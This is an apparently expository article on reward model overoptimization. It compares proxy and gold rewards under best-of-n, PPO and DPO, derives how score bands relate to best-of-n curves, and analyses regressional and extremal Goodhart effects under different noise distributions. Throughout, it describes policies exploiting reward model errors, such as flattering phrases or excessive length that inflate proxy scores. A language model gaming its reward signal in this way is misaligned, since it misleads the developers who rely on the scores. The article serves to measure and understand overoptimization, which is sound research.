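# Where gold-reward divergence appears in best-of-n and reinforcement-learning overoptimization experiments

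## Gold rewards, proxy rewards and how experiments apply optimization

Developers of chat assistants train their language models to write responses that people rate highly. People can't rate every response used in training, so developers first train a reward model to predict human judgement, then train the language model to write responses with high predicted scores. The predictions contain errors, so if developers optimize hard enough, the predicted score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this effect reward model overoptimization.

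Predicted score and true quality could diverge in this way for at least two reasons. The reward model might be roughly right about ordinary responses but badly wrong about a few of those it scores highest. Or the language model's whole output could shift toward responses that the reward model misjudges, with errors no worse among the top scorers than among the rest. A developer who believed the first explanation would distrust the top-scoring responses, while one who believed the second would limit how far training moves the model.

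### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimize

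$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 1 point therefore means a predicted 73% chance that a person picks the higher scorer, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. This link between score differences and choice probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model. Since only differences enter, adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

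Goodhart's law is the economics adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies it to reward models. To find out when a reward model ceases to be a good measure, an experimenter needs to know true quality at many levels of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers for this. They trained a range of policies (language models that generate responses) with different amounts of pressure towards one reward model's scores, and asked the labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the pressure increased, preference for the policies' summaries first rose and then fell.

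Such curves require a lot of human labeling. In a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, the training portion alone took thousands of labeler hours. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of the task. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point after 2,500 comparisons. At that precision, measuring ten levels of optimization for each of ten reward models would take 250,000 comparisons, nearly four times the whole dataset.

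### A gold model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labelers by using a large, fixed reward model instead. They defined its output, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They then trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels. Its output is the proxy reward, the only score that the optimization uses. Scoring a response with the gold model costs very little compared with hiring a labeler, so they could measure the gold reward at any point they chose.

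Their gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, with a ranking of 9 yielding 36 preference pairs. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The gold model is therefore based on human judgement, but the experiment works whether or not the model captured that judgement well.

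The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw two responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, a GPT-3 model that has already learned from human demonstrations.
2. Score both with the gold model and always mark the higher scorer as preferred. (Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, and got noisier results.)
3. Repeat until there are 100,000 comparisons, and hold out 10% of them for validation.
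4. Train proxies of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000.
5. Optimize against one proxy, and record proxy reward and gold reward along the way.

To put the two rewards on a common scale, Gao and colleagues recentre every reward model so that the reference policy's average score is 0, and they set the variance of the gold scores to 1. The labelling rule in step 2 gives a pair the same label whether the gold scores differ slightly or greatly, so a proxy trained on these labels ends up with the wrong degree of confidence. They correct this by rescaling each proxy's scores until its predicted probabilities best match a validation set of soft labels, which record the gold model's confidence in each preference. They make all these adjustments after the experiments. The ranking of responses stays the same, so best-of-n selection is unaffected, and they consider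 an effect on reinforcement learning unlikely.

The proxy–gold gap is proxy reward minus gold reward on this common scale. By construction, it averages zero at the reference policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for each response but uses a different scale, standardizing proxy and gold scores against one pool of outputs from unoptimized models. This probably affects the size of the gap. Matching soft labels should compress a noisy proxy's scores, because its large score differences predict less than they appear to, whereas standardizing gives every proxy the same spread. Gap sizes from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

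In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, average gold reward first rises and then falls as optimization against the proxy continues. Overoptimization is the range where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports this pattern for rewards computed from written grading criteria.

Later experiments have also extended the design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They draw 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and pair them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they sample each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which adds noise and is closer to how people behave. Wang and colleagues average the scores of two gold models from different model families and check the result against two language-model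 judges from a third family. The judges agree with the averaged gold model on about 85% and 86% of the pairs in a calibration set.

That check addresses a weakness in using a gold model, which is still a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same kind of response, the proxy–gold gap will not show the error, and top-scoring responses could look better than a person would find them. The setup also doesn't capture the difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want. It does cleanly measure how a learned copy of a scoring rule diverges from the original.

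### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference methods

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a proxy. Draw n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, score each with the proxy, and keep the highest scorer. The language model itself does not change, and a larger n means stronger optimization. One batch of N samples is enough for a whole curve. For any n up to N, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is a weighted average of the gold scores in the batch, where the sample with proxy rank $i$ (1 is the worst, N the best) has weight

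$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

the chance that it comes out on top in a random subset of size n. As n grows, the weight moves to the highest ranks.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. The policy writes a response, the proxy scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable. Gao and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO tracks the ratio between the new policy's probability for an output and the probability under the recent policy that produced it. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for a large jump in any one update. Many small updates can still carry the policy a long way. For this reason developers often subtract a penalty from the reward:

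$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues include it partly to keep the policy's outputs close to those that the reward model met in training. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 in all their runs except those that study the penalty itself. The contrast with best-of-n bears directly on where a gap can appear. Best-of-n only ever returns something that the reference policy wrote, while reinforcement learning can arrive at responses that the reference policy would practically never produce.

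Direct preference methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the penalized objective above, whose exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

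$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward-model loss and obtain a loss for the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

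In DPO, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Related methods such as IPO and SLiC keep the preference pairs but change the loss. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists DPO and its relatives among the methods that overoptimize, even though they use no separate proxy.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

To draw a curve, experimenters need a horizontal axis, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy:

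$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To calculate the divergence, we draw responses from the optimized policy, find how many times more likely each one is than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If a filter keeps only the top 1% of the reference policy's responses, each remaining response becomes 100 times more likely, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

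Best-of-n resembles such a filter with a soft edge. Let $u$ be a response's proxy rank among everything the reference policy might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ over the selected responses is $-1/n$, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is

$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

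The table gives some values, along with $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) and the probability $1 - 0.99^n$ that the selected response is in the top 1% of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Chance that the pick is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | over 99.9% |

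In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 10 samples to 60,000 takes 6,000 times as much compute but adds only 8.6 nats. OpenAI therefore recommends best-of-n only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better response, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeats among the n samples are unlikely, which requires $n^2\delta$ to be far below 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of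 the most likely response. Paragraph-length answers should meet that condition easily, but a two-word answer with a probability of 1% breaks it at n = 10. On prompts with short answers, the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues write their curves in terms of $d$ because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. A policy's KL divergence can rise because it has picked up a new turn of phrase that affects neither proxy reward nor gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence.

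## Three meanings of "where the gap appears"

Each point on an overoptimization curve is an average over all of one policy's responses, whether the horizontal axis shows n, KL divergence or training steps. The curve shows how large the proxy–gold gap is at each level of optimization, but not which responses the gap comes from. So the claim that the gap appears "at high scores" could refer to any of three measurements.

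1. The gap at a given optimization strength. Optimize to some level, average proxy reward and gold reward over the resulting policy's responses, and subtract. Then repeat at other levels.
2. The gap in a score band of reference-policy responses. Draw many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, sort them by proxy reward, and compare the gap in the top 1%, say, with the gap further down. This involves no optimization at all.
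3. The gap among the outputs of one trained policy. Take a policy that has finished training, draw many responses from it, and compare its own highest scorers with the rest.

Most papers plot the gap only against optimization strength. Gao and colleagues do so for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a follow-up study, uses the same KL formula for its best-of-n axis. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar mean scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policies gave the higher mean. This result shows when in training the gap appears,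 but we can't tell from mean scores whether it comes from a few outputs or all of them.

People often draw conclusions about score bands anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. This claim is about the outputs at the top of the reference policy's score range. For best-of-n, a short derivation shows how far a curve of averages can support such a claim.

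### From score bands to best-of-n curves

As before, let $u$ be a response's proxy rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let $g(u)$ be the mean gold reward of the responses at rank $u$. If we knew $g$, we would know the gold reward in every score band. Best-of-n returns a response of rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected gold reward is

$$G(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

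Now draw one more response. The best of n + 1 responses ranks at least as high as the best of the first n. If $g$ never falls as rank rises, the extra draw can't lower expected gold reward, and so $G$ never falls either. For a smooth $g$, integration by parts gives the size of the step:

$$G(n+1) - G(n) = \int_0^1 g'(u)\, u^n (1-u)\, du.$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is never negative, so $G$ can fall only if the slope $g'$ is negative somewhere. A falling best-of-n curve therefore proves that gold reward drops somewhere as proxy rank rises. A widening gap does not prove this, because random error in the proxy alone can widen the gap while gold reward keeps rising.

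The converse doesn't hold. Gold reward might collapse in the top 0.1% of responses by proxy reward, but at n = 10 only 1% of picks come from there, so a gold-reward curve that stops at n = 10 could still rise throughout.

How precisely does the curve locate a drop? The weight $u^n(1-u)$ peaks at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the step from n to n + 1 depends mostly on the slope of $g$ near the top $1/(n+1)$ of responses. The weight is broad, though. Let $q = 1-u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that outscore the pick. For large n, $nq$ approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives

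$$\log(1/q) \approx \log n + Z,$$

where $Z$ has a Gumbel distribution with standard deviation $\pi/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.28$. Plotted against $\log n$, then, the best-of-n curve is $g$ (as a function of $\log(1/q)$) after smoothing by a Gumbel kernel. One standard deviation is a factor of $e^{1.28} \approx 3.6$ in rank, and the curve locates a drop only to within about that factor. At n = 1,000, the middle 90% of picks range from the top 0.3% to the top 0.005%.

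Smoothing also makes a sudden drop in $g$ hard to tell from a gradual one. Suppose gold reward declines gradually between 3.6 times some rank fraction and 1/3.6 of that fraction, instead of dropping all at once at the fraction itself. The standard deviation of the transition in the best-of-n curve rises only from 1.28 to about 1.48, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. Exact values of $G$ at every n would determine $g$ completely, since the numbers $G(n)/n$ are the moments of $g$, but recovering a function from its moments turns small errors in the curve into very large errors in $g$.

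### An example with a worthless top 1%

Suppose that gold reward equals proxy rank, except that the top 1% of responses is worth zero. Best-of-n then earns nothing whenever at least one of its n draws lands in the top 1%. The chance that none does is $0.99^n$, and in that case the pick has an average rank of $0.99 \cdot n/(n+1)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$G(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} \cdot 0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

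The mean proxy rank of the pick is $n/(n+1)$. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that this is exact even for any finite pool of responses, as long as no scores tie. In the table, the gap is mean proxy rank minus mean gold reward, after shifting both to zero at n = 1.

| n | Mean proxy rank | Mean gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
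| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The gap grows smoothly with optimization strength, but it rises in a single step across score bands, from about zero in the lower 99% to about one in the top 1%. The average gap at n = 100 is 0.62, but no single response has a gap near that size, because 63% of the picks have a gap near one and the others have almost none.

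Gold reward peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie, although only the top 1% of responses are worthless. Reading best-of-10 as "the top 10%" would therefore overstate the size of the worthless band by a factor of ten. The peak comes early because each extra draw brings a further 1% risk of losing nearly everything, and by n = 9 another draw improves the pick's average rank by only about 1%. If the worthless band is the top fraction $\varepsilon$, the same algebra puts the peak at $n + 1 = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a peak near n = 100 would point to a fault in the top 0.01%. The point where gold reward falls most steeply on a logarithmic n axis is a better guide to the band's location. It is near $n = 1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 here.

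Gao and colleagues also plot mean gold reward against mean proxy reward. Each point is still an average over one policy, but the plot is particularly easy to misread as showing the gold reward at each proxy score. In the example, best-of-10 would appear at a proxy rank of 0.91 and a gold reward of 0.81, although the responses with a proxy rank of 0.91 have a gold reward of 0.91.

### Score bands from existing data

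Measuring $g$ directly requires many responses per prompt, each with a proxy score and a gold score. Best-of-n studies that use a gold model usually have this data because of how they compute their curves. The obvious way to estimate $G(n)$ is to draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) call this very wasteful in *WebGPT*, a paper on a language model that answers questions using web searches. Each estimate uses n answers, and the answers drawn for one value of n are not reused for the next.

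Nakano and colleagues instead take a weighted average over one ranked pool, weighting each answer by its chance of ranking highest in a random subset of size n. The estimator is unbiased because a random subset of a random pool is itself a random sample of size n. They compute it for each question and then average over questions.

They had no gold model, so they used a second reward model trained on a separate split of the human comparisons. Its estimates were good predictors of human preference up to n = 64, but they expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator with a true gold model, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes it in the same form, with one model to rank samples and another to evaluate them.

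The estimator is weak when n is close to the pool size N, because it gives the top answer in the pool a weight of n/N. That weight is 10% when n is a tenth of N and 100% when n = N, so the last point of a best-of-n curve depends on a single response per prompt.

The same pool can also yield score bands, with no further sampling. Sort its N responses by proxy reward, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest), and average the gold rewards of the top k:

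$$T(k) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N} r_{\text{gold}}(S_i).$$

This top-k average estimates mean gold reward in the top k/N of the reference policy's responses. For a band that excludes the very top, such as responses between the top 5% and the top 1%, the average includes only responses between the two cut-offs. OpenAI describes best-of-n as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution, but the two differ considerably in the worked example. Best-of-100 has a mean gold reward of 0.36, since 37% of its picks come from below the top 1%, while the top-k average for the top 1% is zero, apart from small errors at the band's edge.

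The samples don't have to be enormous. With 1,000 responses to each of 200 prompts, the top 1% contains 2,000 responses. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 within that band, the standard error of the band's mean is about 0.02, or somewhat more because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. Gao and colleagues extended one best-of-n run to n = 60,000, for which the estimator needs at least 60,000 responses per prompt. The top 1% would then contain at least 600 responses per prompt.

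The same analysis is far more expensive with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048 on summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE. They reported labelers' preference rates at each n, so their results also show quality by optimization strength. Finding a score band would require labelers to also judge a sample of the high-scoring summaries that best-of-n did not select.

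Ties in stored scores can blur the edges of narrow bands. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* saved rewards in a low-precision number format, and only 6–40% of the values in a prompt's pool were distinct, depending on the configuration. At 6%, a pool of 1,000 responses has about 60 distinct scores, so a single tie could straddle the boundary of the top 1%, which contains only ten responses. Anyone reanalysing old data for narrow bands should check for ties first.

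### The outputs of one trained policy

A trained policy's top scorers are not the same responses as the reference policy's, and looking at one or the other can lead to opposite conclusions about where the gap appears. In the earlier example, the reference policy's top 1% of responses are worthless. If reinforcement learning pushes a policy until everything it writes would score in that top 1%, all its outputs are worth zero. Its highest scorers have almost the same gap as its lowest, so the gap is spread almost evenly across its outputs, even though all of it lies in the top 1% on the reference policy's scale.

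The reverse can also happen. During training, a policy might learn to include a flattering phrase in 5% of its outputs, and those outputs might receive inflated proxy rewards. Its highest-scoring outputs would then have a large gap. If the reference policy never uses the phrase, even a very large sample from it would show no problem.

Best-of-n rules out this second case. It changes how often each proxy rank comes up but not the mix of responses at each rank, so the same function $g$ describes the reference policy and every best-of-n policy. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective also preserves the relative frequencies of responses with equal proxy reward, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends, for a given prompt, only on proxy reward. In practice, reinforcement learning stops well short of that solution and often runs without the penalty. Among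 responses with equal proxy reward, it may favour whichever kind the updates happen to reach first. A measurement of $g$ on the reference policy therefore may not hold for a trained one.

Stiennon and colleagues report some within-policy figures, though not by score band. When labelers compared two summaries from the same policy, the larger reward model agreed with them 69.7% of the time for a supervised policy and 62.3% for one trained with reinforcement learning. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points. Much of the decline could come from the summaries having become more alike. The figures cover all pairs, so they don't show whether the disagreements involved the highest-scoring summaries.

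### Two traps in combining prompts

So far, each response has been ranked only against others to the same prompt. Ranking the responses to all prompts in one list and looking at the highest scores can create a spurious gap.

Preference training determines scores only up to a constant per prompt, because the reward-model loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another leaves the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that human-written summaries average zero, and Gao and colleagues also recentre theirs. Both apply a single shift to the whole dataset, which leaves any differences between prompts in place.

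A proxy whose score is the gold reward plus an offset that depends only on the prompt makes no mistakes in ranking responses to the same prompt. Suppose gold reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every prompt, and the offsets are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If an experimenter pools all responses and takes the top 1% by proxy reward, their average proxy–gold gap is 4.8, because this mostly selects prompts with large offsets. The selected responses are on average only 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean for their own prompt, compared with 2.7 for the top 1% within each prompt.

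Best-of-n with this proxy would lose nothing, since it only compares responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, although in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. Real offsets may be smaller than in this example, but the training loss doesn't limit them. A gold model trained on preference pairs also has offsets, so the pooled gap mixes two sets of arbitrary constants.

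The remedy is to rank responses within each prompt, or to subtract each prompt's mean before comparing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the second approach. It draws eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and measures how much higher the selected response scores than a random pick from the same eight, so any constant that a judge model adds to all of a prompt's scores cancels out.

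Averaging over prompts creates a different problem, which careful ranking doesn't remove. Suppose the worthless top 1% exists for only 10 prompts in 100, and for the other 90 gold reward equals proxy rank throughout. Average gold reward climbs to 0.94 at about n = 40 and then slips to 0.90 by n = 1,000. By then gold reward is close to zero on the 10 affected prompts, but the average could be mistaken for a slight decline on all 100. With only 2 affected prompts, the average levels off near 0.98 with no visible fall. A falling average proves that gold reward drops as proxy rank rises for at least some prompts, but it doesn't show how many, and such drops can still occur on some prompts when the average is steady.

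Results on individual prompts can differ greatly from the average. Gao and colleagues print the answers selected by a 12-million-parameter proxy for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the highest-scoring answer is "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it is an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 it is one about a pothole (0.55). Each value comes from a single response, so much of the variation may be chance. The estimator of Nakano and colleagues would reduce that variation at moderate n. It also produces a separate curve for each prompt before averaging, so an experimenter could count the prompts on which gold reward falls.

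## What random error in the proxy predicts for the highest scores

Top-scoring responses can have a large gap between proxy and gold reward even if the proxy is as accurate for them as for other responses. A high proxy reward partly reflects quality and partly reflects random error in the response's favor, and stricter selection on proxy reward selects for more of both. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. It provides a useful baseline, because only a gap larger than this effect predicts suggests that the proxy is less accurate for top-scoring responses.

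### Independent noise

Suppose that proxy reward is $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where gold reward $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. How much gold reward should we expect from a response with a proxy reward of $\hat{x}$?

The covariance between $X$ and $X + Z$ is just $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, since the noise is unrelated to $X$. Now define

$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

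The remainder $X - k\hat{X}$ has zero covariance with $\hat{X}$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the proxy reward carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = k\hat{x}.$$

Expected gold reward is the proxy score multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove this and show that it holds approximately for small bounded noise of any shape, as long as gold reward is normal.

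If gold reward and noise both have a variance of 1, then $k = 1/2$ and the proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying these averages by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the average proxy reward of the selected response, and half of that is its average gold reward.

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
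|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The score bands of the reference policy show the same pattern. The average gap is 1.24 in the top 10% of responses, 1.88 in the top 1% and 2.38 in the top 0.1%. It is zero at the median and negative below it, so the lowest-scoring responses have higher gold rewards, on average, than their proxy scores.

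The gap is therefore largest among the highest scorers, but it grows in proportion to the score, with no threshold above which the proxy stops working. Average gold reward at proxy rank $u$ is $\Phi^{-1}(u)/\sqrt{2}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so it keeps rising all the way to the top.

These are averages. Among responses with the same proxy score, gold reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71 in this example, so a few top-scoring responses with lower gold reward than predicted are not much evidence against the noise model.

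### Rescaling can remove a gap but not a fall

Halving every proxy score makes the expected gold reward at each rescaled score equal to that score. For example, a response with a rescaled score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 2. The average gap is therefore zero in every score band and at every n. But best-of-n depends only on rank, so it still selects the same responses, with the same gold rewards.

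The size of a gap thus depends on the proxy's calibration, but a fall in gold reward does not. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note that transforming the proxy's scores without changing their ranking leaves the whole gold-reward curve unchanged.

Gao and colleagues' rescaling to soft labels has roughly the same effect as halving does here. If the noise were normal and independent, and the two scales matched, the rescaling should remove most of the regressional gap. A large remaining gap would then suggest some other kind of error. The correction is only approximate, though, because matching choice probabilities isn't quite the same as matching average gold rewards.

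### When independent noise can make gold reward fall

Gao and colleagues conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. Gold reward fell in their experiments, so either the noise violated the proof's assumptions or some other effect was present.

Gui and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of gold reward, independent noise never makes expected gold reward fall as the proxy score rises if the noise has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and Laplace noise (whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak) all qualify. For normal noise, the slope of expected gold reward against proxy score is the variance of gold reward among responses with that score, divided by the variance of the noise, so it cannot be negative. In the example above, the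 slope is 0.5 divided by 1, which agrees with $k = 1/2$.

Independent noise without this property can make gold reward fall as n grows. Suppose a proxy matches gold reward exactly, except that it adds 10 points to the 1% of responses that contain a certain phrase, whatever their quality. If gold rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the gold reward of best-of-n climbs to about 1.54 near n = 25, falls to about 0.82 near n = 230, and returns to 1.50 by n = 1,000. At small n, the phrase rarely turns up. At around n = 200, one or two responses usually contain it, and one of them is selected even if it is mediocre. At n = 1,000, about ten contain it, and the best of these is selected.

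In this example, gold reward rises with proxy rank, drops where the responses with the phrase begin, and then rises again. The best-of-n curve also changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can remove changes of direction but can't add any, so if a best-of-n curve rises, falls and rises again, gold reward must change direction at least twice as proxy rank increases.

### Extremal Goodhart

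Extremal Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because the proxy stops predicting gold reward well far from its training data. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer improves quality. In other experiments, they have seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would be better. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward in their paper's curves.

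Several observations would favour this explanation over ordinary noise:

- Gold reward falls as proxy rank rises. Log-concave independent noise can't produce this.
- A correction that works for ordinary responses fails at the top. With normal gold reward and normal noise, one scale factor, estimated from the middle 90% of responses, also removes the gap in the top 1%. Extremal Goodhart would leave a gap there.
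- New preference labels for high-scoring responses shrink the gap far more than the same number of labels for ordinary ones.

The scale-factor test can mislead if gold reward has a ceiling. When gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, it can't keep rising with a proxy score that has no upper limit, so the two diverge at the highest scores even under harmless noise. A ceiling alone doesn't make gold reward fall, but a fall could still come from noise that isn't log-concave.

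It is also unclear how cleanly the two effects can be separated. In an online discussion of the scaling-law experiments, one reader doubted that Goodhart effects would divide as neatly as the terms of a fitted curve. The reply was that noise satisfying the proof's assumptions can be separated, but the rest is somewhat blurry. The phrase example fits both descriptions. The bonus is independent of gold reward, so it is noise by definition. But it is also a feature that the proxy misjudges, perhaps because the training data contained few examples, which looks like extremal Goodhart, and the rewards alone can't determine which label is right.

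### Light tails and heavy tails

At very high scores, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with positive $t$. Student's t, Pareto and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. When two heavy-tailed variables have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is very large, not because both are fairly large.

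Suppose, for example, that half of all responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. A response with a proxy score of $s$ is either a good one with an error of $s - 1$ or a bad one with an error of $s$. The odds that it is good are the error density at $s - 1$ divided by the error density at $s$. The table shows the probability that the response is good for three error distributions with different shapes, each with a scale of 1.

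| Proxy score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

Under normal noise, an error of 20 is far rarer than an error of 19, so a response that scores 20 is almost certainly good. Under Student's t noise, the two errors are nearly equally likely, so the score is weak evidence of quality. Under Laplace noise, the borderline case, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, so the probability that the response is good stays at 73% for all scores above 1.

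Gui and colleagues prove three limits for any bounded gold reward with independent noise. As the proxy score grows, expected gold reward approaches its maximum under normal noise, a plateau under Laplace noise, and the reference policy's average under heavy-tailed noise.

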